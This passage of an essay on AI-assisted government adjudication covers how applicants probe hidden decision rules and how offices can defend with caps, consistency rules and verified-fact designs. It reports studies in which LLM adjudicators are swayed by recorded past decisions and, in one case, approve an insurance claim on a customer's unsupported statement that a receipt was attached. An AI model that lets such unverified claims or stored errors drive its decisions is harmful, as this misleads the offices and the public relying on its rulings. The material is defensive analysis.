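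Ghalme and colleagues prove a more general version. Hiding the rule can only turn approvals into refusals, because an applicant who knows the rule can find any worthwhile change that an uninformed one might stumble on. Let E be the share of applicants who lose their approval this way. The unqualified people among them were already mistakes under the open rule, so their share is at most err(f, f), and the rest of E consists of qualified people. It follows that

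price of opacity ≥ E − 2·err(f, f)

If the open rule gets 3% of applicants wrong and hiding the rule makes 10% of applicants lose their approval, secrecy adds at least four percentage points of error.

The error that secrecy adds shrinks slowly as applicants get better at guessing the rule. People who change their features try to get just past the threshold and no further, so a slightly wrong guess leaves many of them just short. Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending platform, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples of other people's results. Secrecy added about nine percentage points of error when applicants had few examples, and still added about four when they had 4,096 each.

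Secrecy was also unfair to people with few contacts. Among qualified applicants who would have passed under an open rule, roughly half failed when they had seen only a handful of results. One simulated borrower would have passed with her true details, but the lender had refused all except one of the contacts she learned from, so she changed her details and failed.

These tests simulated applicants' behaviour and used a rule designed for applicants who know it. By contrast, in the Kenyan phone experiment, which involved real people, the standard rule did better when hidden than either rule did when published. But each challenge lasted only a week, so participants had little time to work out the rule. Secrecy probably works best with a standard rule that applicants have not yet had much chance to study.

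### Telling applicants part of the rule

An office can also disclose only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who start with beliefs about what the rule might be. The office can truthfully rule out some possibilities, and applicants then choose what to change by weighing their chance of approval against the effort required.

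In one of their examples, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those with at least 1.9 qualify. The office sets the bar for approval at 2, and raising a score by one point costs an applicant as much as approval is worth. If the office publishes the bar, everyone above 1 raises their score to 2, so the office wrongly approves everyone between 1 and 1.9 and decides only 55% of cases correctly.

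Now suppose applicants think there is a 90% chance that the bar is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the office doesn't tell them which. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 and adds only a 10% chance of approval, so people who climb to 1.8 stop there and fail. Those who start above 1.9 go on to 2 because it costs them less than 0.1, and the office decides every case correctly.

That office was lucky in what people happened to believe. A deliberately vague announcement can sometimes achieve the same. Suppose people qualify at 50, the bar is 55, and approval is worth ten points of effort. Applicants think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 49 to 63. A formula that Cohen and colleagues derive for evenly spread beliefs covers the office's options:

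- It stays silent. Each extra point adds a 1 in 14 chance of approval, which is worth about 0.7 points of effort and costs 1. Nobody climbs, and the office wrongly refuses people between 50 and 55.
- It publishes the bar. Everyone above 45 climbs to 55, and the office wrongly approves people between 45 and 50.
- It announces that the bar is between 54 and 60. Each point in that range now adds a 1 in 6 chance, worth about 1.7 points of effort, so anyone who climbs goes all the way to 60. That pays only for people who start above 50, and the office makes no mistakes.

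This accuracy requires more effort from the qualified applicants. Someone with a true score of 52 spends eight points of effort when three would have been enough. The office could have made the same decisions by openly raising the bar to 60, so vagueness is mainly useful to an office that can't move its bar.

Cohen and colleagues also show that in their single-score model, with the bar at or above the true qualifying score, silence never causes more wrongful approvals than full disclosure does. Full disclosure never causes more wrongful denials than any other policy. An office that mostly fears fraud could therefore choose silence, while one that mostly fears turning away honest people could choose full disclosure.

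These results assume that the office knows what applicants believe and that applicants can't test those beliefs. Four yes-or-no answers would narrow the 14-point range to less than a point, so an office that makes a vague announcement also needs to limit how often applicants can query it.

### Randomness

Randomness can keep applicants uncertain even if they know the whole rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half of the applicants are qualified and half are not, and an unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one by giving up half the value of approval. A fixed rule can't separate them. If it approves those who look qualified, everyone will look qualified, and the office will be right half the time.

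If the office always approves people who look qualified and approves the others on a coin toss, faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance from 50% to 100%. That gain exactly offsets the burden of faking, so nobody fakes. The office approves all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

Such a rule is hard to maintain. Once everyone is honest, the office can see who is unqualified and has an incentive to refuse them all, and applicants who expect that will go back to faking. Braverman and Garg prove that in their basic model, any random rule that beats the best fixed rule leaves the office with this incentive. They also note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, which would forbid the coin toss.

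Repeated attempts are a further problem. If the office tosses a new coin each time, an unqualified applicant who can apply three times has an 87.5% chance of approval, and overall accuracy falls to about 56%. To prevent this, the office would have to toss once per case and keep the result.

Making the warnings randomly wrong works little better. Suppose each warning in the tax example is wrong one time in five. An applicant can enter each amount nine times and trust the most common result. This takes 63 attempts instead of seven and finds the right range about 87% of the time. Honest applicants get a misleading answer one time in five.

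Choosing at random whom to check avoids most of these objections. The randomness only affects who gets audited, not who gets a permit, and applicants can't find a safe amount to claim if any return might be checked. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the decision-maker noisier information instead. In some of their examples, this improves accuracy and also treats groups with different costs of gaming more equally. It is also easier to commit to than making decisions at random, since an office can't use a detail it never receives.

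### The Ladder

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have dealt with probing for years. Contestants submit predictions, and the organiser scores them against hidden answers and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. A contestant who keeps submitting can learn about the hidden answers from the scores alone. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated an attack that combined random guesses according to their scores. Within a thousand submissions, its score on 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers rose from 50% to 80%, although it could not predict anything new.

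Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simple defence:

1. Keep each contestant's best published score.
2. Score each new submission privately.
3. If it beats the old best by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Contestants can submit as often as they like, but they learn almost nothing from most attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the board announces an improvement only if it is at least 0.01, so it can announce only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions arrive. It never shows the smaller differences between submissions that the attack depends on.

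An attacker who makes k submissions to an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden answers can push the error up at least in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows roughly as the cube root of log(k)/n. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's bound grows tenfold and the Ladder's grows by about a quarter. The extra protection had little downside in practice. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions through a version of the Ladder, the ranking barely changed.

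A permit portal that shows a compliance score could update it only after a substantial improvement. Applicants could then no longer find what raises the score by changing one phrase at a time. But an honest owner who fixes one small defect would also see the same score and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

The Ladder's guarantee also doesn't match what a permit office cares about, because it keeps a score accurate across thousands of hidden answers, while a permit applicant needs only one approval. If an unqualified application has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, withholding the score stops the applicant from improving those odds between attempts but doesn't lower them. The office needs a cap to limit the number of attempts.

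### Building a rate limit

A cap requires verified identity, because people can otherwise evade it by opening more accounts. Naito (2026) therefore treats the two as inseparable in *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for protecting human reviewers from large numbers of AI-assisted submissions. Tax offices already know who is filing, but a free pre-check tool may not identify its users.

The office then has to decide whether to set the cap per person or per case. A cap per person is simple, but once an applicant reaches it, a spouse, a business partner or a new company can take over. A cap per case applies to the building lot, the shipment or the tax year, whoever submits it. This works well for permits, since a lot is hard to duplicate, but less well for customs, because an importer can send the same product in a hundred shipments and try a different description on each.

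Fees can replace a hard cap. Another attempt was worth $100 to the earlier applicant with a 2% chance of a $5,000 approval, so a $150 fee from the third attempt onward should stop the search. A qualified applicant whose description was unclear might have an 80% chance next time, which makes the attempt worth $4,000 and the fee worth paying. In principle, then, the fee deters applicants who have little chance of approval. But a poor household may not have $150, and a developer who stands to gain $500,000 will pay it for a 2% chance.

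Waiting periods make applicants spend time instead of money. A week between answers turns the seven-step search into a seven-week one, a serious delay for an importer with goods at the port but a minor one for someone preparing a tax return early. Naito describes a stricter version in which the applicant, or a hired stand-in, must spend verified hours waiting for each unusually heavy submission. Even this would not deter valuable applications. If approval is worth $10,000, a stand-in earns $30 an hour and the submission requires twice the basic wait, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the applicant. Naito offers the scheme only as proof that applicants can be required to spend verified time, and hopes someone will find a less burdensome way to do it.

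Finally, the office needs to recognise the same application when it comes back in different words. Comparing text is a weak test because a language model can rewrite every sentence. The office would do better to compare the underlying facts, such as the lot number, dimensions, materials, supplier and value, and count a match as another attempt on the old case.

The search for matches has to be narrow. Suppose the office compares each new application with 100,000 old ones and wrongly declares a match once in a million comparisons. Nearly one honest application in ten would then have a false match. Comparing only applications that share a lot, product or preparer avoids most of these errors, though a broker's honest applications will resemble one another because the same person wrote them. The office should probably examine a match more closely before deducting an attempt from the applicant.

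### Splitting attempts

Applicants who pool their results weaken fees, waiting periods and duplicate checks as much as they weaken caps on attempts. If seven clients of one tax preparer file one after another, they can complete the halving search with one attempt each, and the preparer can use the result for the eighth client.

Zheng calculated that if one contestant controls M accounts, the bound on the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of M, so eight accounts double it and a thousand multiply it by ten. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission gets at least as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt assumed one account per team, as competition rules usually require, and suggested a more conservative design for organisers who can't rely on that.

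Competition organisers can ban second accounts, but a tax office can hardly limit preparers to one client. It could cap attempts per preparer, but a cap low enough to constrain a small dishonest firm would shut down a large honest one. Looking for patterns across returns, as the Australian tax office did, seems more promising. An office might notice that a firm's claims are gradually converging on one amount.

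An adjudicator could also give different applicants different hidden limits, so that one applicant's answer is little help in guessing another's limit. This is probably fine for a rule about whom to audit, where it amounts to random checking, but a rule about who qualifies would then treat like cases differently, which an adjudicator is supposed to avoid.

### When capped applications get heavier

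Fewer applications do not necessarily mean less work. Naito describes the load on reviewers with a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month, each takes two hours to review, and its staff have 2,400 hours. The reviews take 2,000 hours, so the office can keep up. It then caps submissions at 1,000 a month, and applicants use AI to put more into each one. If L rises to three hours, the office needs 3,000 hours and is overloaded, even though the cap has kept V from rising.

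Naito expects this because content is the only thing applicants can still increase under a cap. Similarly, after the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

Naito's remedy is to combine several countable features of a submission, such as its length and number of attachments, into one score. An office would divide each feature by its typical value from a past period and multiply the ratios. With equal weights, a file with twice the usual pages and twice the usual attachments would score 4, while an ordinary file would score 1. Files with high scores would face the extra wait. Scoring takes no reviewer time because nobody has to judge the content, and an applicant can dispute a score by counting again.

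Hiring alone may only postpone the problem. In the model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by about 2.6 years. In Naito's simulations, a cap combined with the score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. A cap alone did no better than hiring in the median case, partly because Naito assumed that running it would divert money from staff. But when L did not grow, the cap kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

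Naito chose the model's parameter ranges without measuring them in any office, and there is no direct evidence on how fast L is growing, which is one of the assumptions that matter most. The three-year figure is therefore best read as a consequence of the assumptions. The model also concerns human reviewers. An AI adjudicator may read a long file almost as easily as a short one, so the constraint would apply to the staff who handle its close calls and appeals. Still, an office that counts only submissions can miss a growing workload.

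### Eighty-four surges in government requests

The best overview of how governments are coping is Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. By flooding they mean a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI makes possible and that strains the service. They searched for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, using language models to propose and research candidates and a person to review the results. A case had to meet three conditions:

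- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper.
- There was evidence that demand had changed, beyond a trend in the numbers alone.
- An official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified, across 11 of the 12 countries. Government officials pointed to AI in 58 of them. In 87% of the cases, the main mechanism was text that is easy to produce, with people still handling the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found that requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. This supports Naito's worry about density, although it doesn't show that caps cause it.

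Governments responded explicitly in just over half of the cases, usually on a small scale. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14, they added obstacles such as fees or blocks. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. In 13, governments made small changes to the design of the service. The Netherlands targeted intermediaries in property-tax appeals by stopping firms from collecting fees on certain requests. This may limit pooled attempts more than a cap on each homeowner's attempts would.

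Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to work against most surges because it has worked before and an office can introduce it quickly. It is less effective against longer requests. It also falls hardest on people with little money or digital skill, a problem discussed in the case for recourse. In many places, the law forbids fees for welfare applications. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services before a surge arrives, so that an office can automatically enforce a cap per claimant.

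The dataset can't show how common flooding is, because it includes only positive cases and leaves out surges that nobody publicly blamed on AI. It also can't show that AI caused these surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether the government responses worked.

The bigger limitation for an adjudicator worried about probing is that the data count requests to a service rather than repeated attempts at the same decision. Most cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, and many may be claiming something they were always entitled to but had found too difficult to ask for. A fee or a cap would turn some of these people away too.

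## The case for holding to earlier answers

Fees and caps limit how often people can ask. An adjudicator could instead let people ask as often as they like but make rewording useless, by changing its decision only when a relevant fact has changed or the applicant supplies one that was missing. An importer who described the same tool case in eleven ways would get the first answer each time.

If an adjudicator holds to its first answer, an unqualified applicant with a 2% chance of a wrongful approval still has a 2% chance after ten attempts, instead of the 18% they would have if each attempt were judged independently. Using a language model to write more versions of the application doesn't raise that chance. Courts follow a similar principle when they refuse to hear the same dispute twice.

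### Comparing facts instead of wording

An office could do this in four steps:

1. Extract the facts that the rules ask about.
2. Find the applicant's earlier attempts on the same product, building or tax year, using near-duplicate detection where the identifiers are missing.
3. Compare the facts one by one, and mark each as unchanged, changed, new or missing.
4. Reopen only the criteria that depend on a changed or new fact, and repeat the earlier answer on the rest.

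The first step involves reading, so it suits a language model. Ordinary software can do the comparison, which prevents persuasive wording from affecting that step.

In a simplified version of the earlier tool case example, the tariff depends only on whether a plastic case has spaces shaped for particular items. A case with such spaces gets the higher duty, while one without them counts as general plastic goods and gets the lower duty. The importer applies for the lower duty three times.

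| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Moulded plastic case with a fitted space for each of eight tools | Polypropylene article for workshop storage | Moulded plastic case with a flat interior and no fitted spaces |
| Material | Plastic | Plastic | Plastic |
| Interior | Fitted spaces | Missing | No fitted spaces |
| What the office does | Refuses the lower duty | Repeats its answer | Reopens the question of the interior |

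The second attempt gives the office no reason to reconsider. Polypropylene is a plastic, and leaving the fitted spaces out of the description doesn't remove them from the case, so the office still relies on what the first attempt said about them. If it treated an omitted fact as a changed one, the importer could get a better ruling by leaving facts out.

The third attempt contradicts the first. The office can't determine from the files alone whether the importer redesigned the case, corrected a mistake or lied, but it can compare them to see what to check, and a sample would probably settle the matter. The comparison also makes gaming riskier. An office will struggle to punish an importer for leaving out a detail, but an importer who denies that the spaces exist has made a false statement, and the office can use the first attempt as evidence.

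Reopening only the affected criteria matters most in long applications. Suppose a garden suite stands too close to the lot line, and the owner makes nine honest corrections to other parts of the plans. If the office reviews everything afresh each time, it has ten chances to miss the problem. Reopening only the affected criteria also spares honest applicants from false objections. If a plan has to meet ten criteria, and the reviewer wrongly objects to each one 5% of the time, every full review has a 40% chance of producing at least one. But the office needs a record of which criteria depend on which facts, because moving a wall can affect several criteria at once.

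The method is most vulnerable at the first step, when the model extracts the facts from an application. If the model mistakes a rewording for a new fact 5% of the time, and each decision has a 2% chance of wrongful approval, the total chance over ten attempts is 2.9%. That is still far below the 18% chance if every attempt were decided afresh. But applicants who get feedback can search for wording that the model misreads, so some would probe the extraction instead of the decision. Before relying on the extracted facts, an office can measure how often rewording changes them. It can also ask applicants to confirm the list of facts, so that anyone who exploits a misreading has to endorse a false statement.

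### Tax rulings and the duty of consistency

Human officials also give different answers to the same question, and tax offices had rules about this long before AI. In the United States, a taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a letter ruling. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) defines this as a written determination about the taxpayer's status or the tax effects of its acts, issued in reply to a written inquiry that the taxpayer makes before filing the return. Without further rules, a company could describe a planned deal in several ways and keep the ruling it liked best.

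A taxpayer who requests a ruling from the IRS has to disclose any earlier ruling on the same or a similar issue, any other pending request, and any request withdrawn before the IRS ruled. The disclosure also has to cover related taxpayers, which makes it harder to try again under another company's name.

A taxpayer who requests a ruling from the IRS can withdraw the request at any time before the IRS signs the ruling. Someone who expects the answer to be no might withdraw, take the same position on the tax return anyway, and hope nobody checks. To make this harder, the office handling the request generally notifies the officials who would examine the return, and may pass on its view of the issue.

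These duties apply to formal requests. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin*, the agency issues no oral rulings, and its oral guidance is advisory only. The IRS therefore doesn't have to honour a casual remark, but a taxpayer can still learn something from an informal conversation. An office that adds a chatbot to its website would need to decide whether conversations with it count as attempts.

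American courts have also developed a duty of consistency, which holds taxpayers to facts they reported in earlier years. Suppose a company receives $50,000 and reports it as a loan, so it owes no tax on the money. Years later the lender forgives the debt, which would normally make the $50,000 taxable. The company, knowing that the IRS can no longer collect tax for the first year, now claims that the money was never a loan and should have been taxed then. If both accounts were accepted, the company would never pay tax on the money.

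The duty of consistency in tax law applies when a taxpayer reported a fact, the IRS relied on it, and the taxpayer tries to change it after the IRS can no longer correct the tax for the earlier year. Courts are generally less willing to apply the duty to a mistake about the law when the IRS knew all the facts. An automated adjudicator could draw the same distinction by holding applicants to the facts they have stated while letting them argue that it misapplied the rules.

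### One tariff ruling per product

An importer in the European Union can ask a national customs authority for binding tariff information, a legal decision on which tariff code applies to a product. The decision is valid throughout the EU. Suppose a product is a close call and each of five countries independently has a 20% chance of choosing the lower-duty code. An importer who submitted the same application in all five would have a 67% chance of getting that code at least once.

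Customs law restricts repeat applications for rulings on the same goods. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as originally adopted, a customs office may not accept an application if the holder of a decision, or someone acting on the holder's behalf, has already applied for the same goods at that or any other customs office. The UK has a similar safeguard for the rulings it issues on goods entering Northern Ireland or the EU. According to *Apply for a Binding Tariff Information decision*, HM Revenue and Customs can refuse an applicant who has sought a decision on the same goods in an EU member state.

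EU decisions also bind the importer, who must declare and use an unfavourable ruling. To rely on a favourable one, the importer must be able to prove that the goods match its description in every respect. This is similar to the fact comparison above, except that the importer must do the matching and customs can check it against the goods.

The ban has gaps. As worded, it covers the holder and anyone acting for the holder, so a separate company importing the same product could still apply elsewhere. Importers can also ask customs for informal, non-binding advice before they apply. The European Commission's *Release of revised guidelines for the Binding Tariff Information process* (2025) still lists preventing "BTI shopping" among the guidance's purposes. Member states issue about 40,000 to 45,000 BTI decisions a year, but the Commission's announcement gives no figure for how many result from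 such shopping.

### Refused food at another port

Importers can also seek a more favourable decision by moving their goods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse imported food that appears unsafe or mislabelled, and the owner must then export or destroy it. Some owners instead ship it to another American port, hoping inspectors there will let it in. The FDA's *Label Requirement for Food That Has Been Refused Admission* (2008) calls this "port shopping" and traces the effort to stop it back to a congressional watchdog's report and Senate hearings in 1998.

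Congress responded in 2002 by shifting the burden of proof for food that had already been refused. Ordinarily, the FDA needs some sign that food breaks the rules before it refuses entry. Once the agency has refused food, however, the United States Code treats it as adulterated unless the person offering it again shows, at the owner's expense, that it complies. An owner who has fixed the problem can still bring the food in, but trying a second port in the hope of a less careful inspector gains nothing if inspectors there know about the first refusal.

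Making sure that the second port knows about a refusal has been harder. In 2008 the FDA proposed that owners mark the shipping containers and documents of refused food "UNITED STATES: REFUSED ENTRY". It withdrew the plan ten years later. By then many shipping documents were electronic, and the agency explained in *Label Requirement for Food That Has Been Refused Admission* (2018) that the proposal had no adequate way to mark them permanently. Importers must now tell the FDA in advance which countries, including the United States, have refused the food. Every port can then see the food's history, provided the importer reports it honestly.

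The Department of Agriculture's rules for imported meat are stricter. The eCFR's *Foreign products offered for importation; reporting of findings to customs* permanently bars the return of meat that inspectors refused and the owner then exported. The owner can't split up a refused batch and needs permission to export it through a different port, which makes the batch easier to track. But if the only problem is the labelling, the owner can correct it under official supervision. The department can be this strict about letting meat back in partly because it offers a separate way to fix innocent mistakes.

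Importers must notify the FDA before food arrives, and the agency refuses shipments whose notices are missing or inaccurate. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) gives importers ten days after a refusal to submit a proper notice. Previously there was no deadline, and the agency had spent weeks and even months reviewing replacements that still didn't comply. Some of those importers may have been testing what would pass, but many were probably just careless.

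These tax, customs and food rules show that governments took repeat attempts seriously enough to legislate against them. The rules' existence is little evidence of how well they work, because an importer who shops around without being caught leaves no record of it.

### Showing a model similar past cases

Treating different applicants alike requires comparing their cases with each other, as well as comparing each applicant's attempts with their earlier ones. A common way to do this with a language model is to retrieve a few similar past cases and include them with the written rules. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the facts of those cases or to the decisions recorded for them.

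One experiment started with paraphrases of nine public policies, including Airbnb refunds and IRS penalty relief, and 310 requests. It used only the 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Each appeared with three past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed so that the rules clearly called for approval or refusal.

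In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved it in three of six tries. Yao and colleagues then added a record of three weaker claims, such as one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. DeepSeek never approved the hot-water request when those claims were listed as failed, and approved it every time when they were listed as successful.

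The researchers also removed the recorded decisions and changed only the facts. The hot-water request won six times out of six beside the weaker claims, but lost every time beside stronger ones, such as a winter stay with no hot water at all. The table gives the average effects across all 65 requests, in percentage points of approval.

| Model | Recorded decisions changed from deny to approve | Facts changed from clear refusals to clear approvals, decisions hidden |
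|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (could be chance) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (could be chance) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (could be chance) | −27.2 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded decisions. With a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only on the point that made it a close call, Sol's decisions shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the recorded ones. But the facts of the past cases still affected both models, and the effect grew to about 40 points with the second set. Strong past cases may help a model notice what a request lacks, or they may raise its standards unfairly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

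The past cases made the strongest models less accurate. On the 39 requests that independent annotators had judged, Sol's decisions matched theirs 94.9% of the time when the prompt included no past cases. Adding retrieved cases with correctly recorded decisions lowered the match rate by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 points for Opus. Most of the 39 requests were close calls, so the annotators' answers are debatable too. Still, an office with a strong model might do better to leave past cases out of the prompt and check for consistency after the model has decided.

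Instructions reduced the effect of past decisions on DeepSeek's approvals but did not remove it. Without an instruction, changing the recorded decisions raised approvals by 39.0 points in this part of the study. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should follow the written criteria reduced the increase to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced it to 29.1. The margins of error overlap, so the warning may not be more effective than the ban.

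Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, so recorded decisions would probably matter less in clear cases. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. Unfortunately, when applicants resubmit or brokers reuse a template, an office will find near-copies of the request being decided in its files.

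### How one wrongful approval could spread

An office that saves its decisions and later shows them to the model can turn one mistake into several. For example, the office might save a wrongful approval and show it to the model alongside a similar application. If the model approves that one too, the saved decisions will include two bad examples.

Yao and colleagues tested part of this process. They built a store of 780 cases and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. When they reversed every recorded decision, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions, or 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. They reversed all the decisions at once, so we can only infer how far a single mistake would spread.

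A rough model gives an idea of the size. Suppose the office shows the three most recent similar cases, and three recorded approvals raise the chance of a wrongful approval by 39 points compared with three refusals. If each case contributes equally, one bad approval adds 13 points to each of the next three decisions, or 0.39 extra wrongful approvals on average. Those mistakes enter the store and cause others, so the expected total is

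0.39 + 0.39² + 0.39³ + … = 0.39 / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.64

Every 100 wrongful approvals would therefore cause about 64 more. The more effective instruction lowers the 0.39 to 0.218, which would reduce the additional wrongful approvals from 64 to about 28.

Choosing the most similar cases instead of the most recent ones could be worse, because an old mistake would never drop out. If it stayed among the three cases shown for the next hundred similar applications, it would directly cause about 13 more wrongful approvals. A broker who noticed the first success could speed this up by copying the successful description for other clients. The office can keep mistakes from spreading this way by storing a decision only after a person has reviewed it.

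### When the earlier answer was wrong

Holding to earlier answers preserves bad ones along with good ones. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly refuses 5% of qualified applicants, or 50 in a thousand, because their descriptions are unclear. If those 50 could reword their descriptions and try again with the same 5% risk, only two or three would be refused again. An adjudicator that repeats its first answer would refuse all 50.

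Some of those people would pass the fact comparison, because a clearer description often supplies a missing fact. For the rest, the office needs a way for a human official to reopen the case. The applicant should have to name the fact that the adjudicator misread or the rule that it misapplied, and the official should rule only on that point, because rereading the whole application would give applicants another chance to succeed through lucky rewording.

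Expiry limits the damage from mistakes that nobody reports. EU tariff decisions generally last three years but can end sooner, according to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*. Customs annuls a decision from its first day if the application was inaccurate or incomplete. A decision lapses when the tariff codes change, and customs can revoke it after a court ruling changes the interpretation of those codes. The importer can also appeal. Expiry lets a persistent gamer try again, but an attempt every three years is much less useful than one every few seconds.

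A stronger objection is that if the first decision becomes the rule for everyone, a broker with a thousand clients can choose which client applies first. The broker might start with a tool case whose fitted spaces are so shallow that they barely count, and win the lower duty. The next client's tool case is nearly identical, but its spaces are a millimetre deeper, and each one after that is slightly deeper again. After twenty approvals, a tool case with deep fitted spaces qualifies for the lower duty.

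The office should compare each application with the written rule and a few reviewed precedents, so that small differences can't add up unnoticed. It should also make a decision binding for the applicant who received it before making it binding for everyone. EU tariff decisions work similarly, binding customs only in relation to the holder. The drawback is that two importers of the same product can pay different duties until someone notices, although the Commission can require a country to revoke a decision.

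Finally, an adjudicator that keeps every earlier answer may treat honest corrections as gaming. The owner who typed half a metre instead of a metre and a half, and then corrects it, changes the fact that caused the refusal, as a liar would. The office should check the new figure, for example with a survey drawing or a site visit, and approve the application if the figure is right. The food rule similarly lets owners prove that refused goods now comply. But a laboratory test is a routine expense for a food importer, while a survey could cost a homeowner more than the correction is worth. For small projects, the office may have to pay for the check itself or accept a cheaper one, such as a dated photograph with a tape measure in it.

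## The case for deciding only on verified facts

An office could require verified evidence for every approval, relying only on records, third-party reports, inspections and documents that someone has checked. A survey, for example, establishes where a wall stands regardless of how the owner describes it. On this view, probing works because adjudicators give weight to statements that take no effort to make. If an applicant's own words can't secure an approval, rewriting them achieves nothing, even with unlimited attempts. The office also has less to hide, because an applicant who is told that a receipt is missing still has to get one.

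### Keeping claims away from the decision

Labelling an applicant's statement as unverified may not stop an automated adjudicator from relying on it. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes an insurance claim for a stand mixer and twelve plates broken by a falling kitchen cabinet. The written criteria require proof of ownership or value, and the insurer's verified fact sheet lists none on file. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused the claim, and the customer replied that a copy of the store receipt was attached. Nothing was attached, and the prompt labelled the reply as the customer's own words and not a verified fact. Haiku still approved the claim because the customer "has now supplied a store receipt".

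Instructions to ignore such claims help some models more than others. A stricter design keeps the claims away from whatever makes the decision:

1. The office fills in a fact sheet from its own records and from third parties such as banks, employers and land registries. Each entry names its source.
2. Applicants' statements go into a separate channel. They can tell the office where to look for evidence, but they can't fill in an entry on the sheet.
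3. An official or a separate program checks the evidence against a source the applicant doesn't control. Only this step can add a fact to the sheet.
4. Fixed rules produce a decision from the sheet alone. If a required fact is missing, the office asks for proof of it.

In the kitchen case, the office would check the customer's reply for an attachment, find none, and ask for the receipt again. If one arrived, the office could compare it with the shop's sales records or the customer's bank statement, and would change "none on file" only after that check.

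Yao and colleagues recommend this route for new evidence, partly because a model told to discount what is said in the conversation may also discount a genuine confirmation that arrives there. Their tests suggest that the design approves most qualified applicants. When they added a verified line supplying the missing item to 116 cases, the models approved 86% to 100% of them.

### Letting ordinary code apply the law

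A language model can read the documents and extract the facts onto the sheet, but the office doesn't need one to apply the rules. Ordinary code can do that. It gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and an official can trace how the code reached its answer.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this division of labour on 100 invented cases under nine sections of the US tax code. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. In the most successful set-up, people had already translated the law into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The model translated the facts of each case into Prolog, with five similar worked cases as a guide, and Prolog calculated the tax.

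| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates both the law and the facts into code | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People translate the law, GPT-5 translates the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| The same, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 |
| People translate the law, GPT-4.1 translates the facts, and the result must match GPT-4.1's own calculation | 47 | 0 | 53 |

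When people translate both the law and the facts, Prolog solves every case correctly, so GPT-5's nine errors with the hand-coded law came from translating the facts. With the more cautious approach in the last row, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, but an official would have had to handle more than half of the cases. Newer models would probably do better in every row.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimate what the errors would cost, counting overpaid tax, the 20% US penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each return the system can't answer. The estimate is $15.78 per return for the best method and about $299 when GPT-5 calculates the tax itself, though the second figure is very uncertain. Small underpayments cost nothing on this measure, which makes sense for a taxpayer but not for a tax office.

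Translating the law into code by hand takes a lot of work, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) have a language model turn tax forms and their instructions into code, then check the code cell by cell and repair the errors using human-written returns. The resulting programs got everything right on 51 returns held back for testing, compared with 66% for the best language model on its own.

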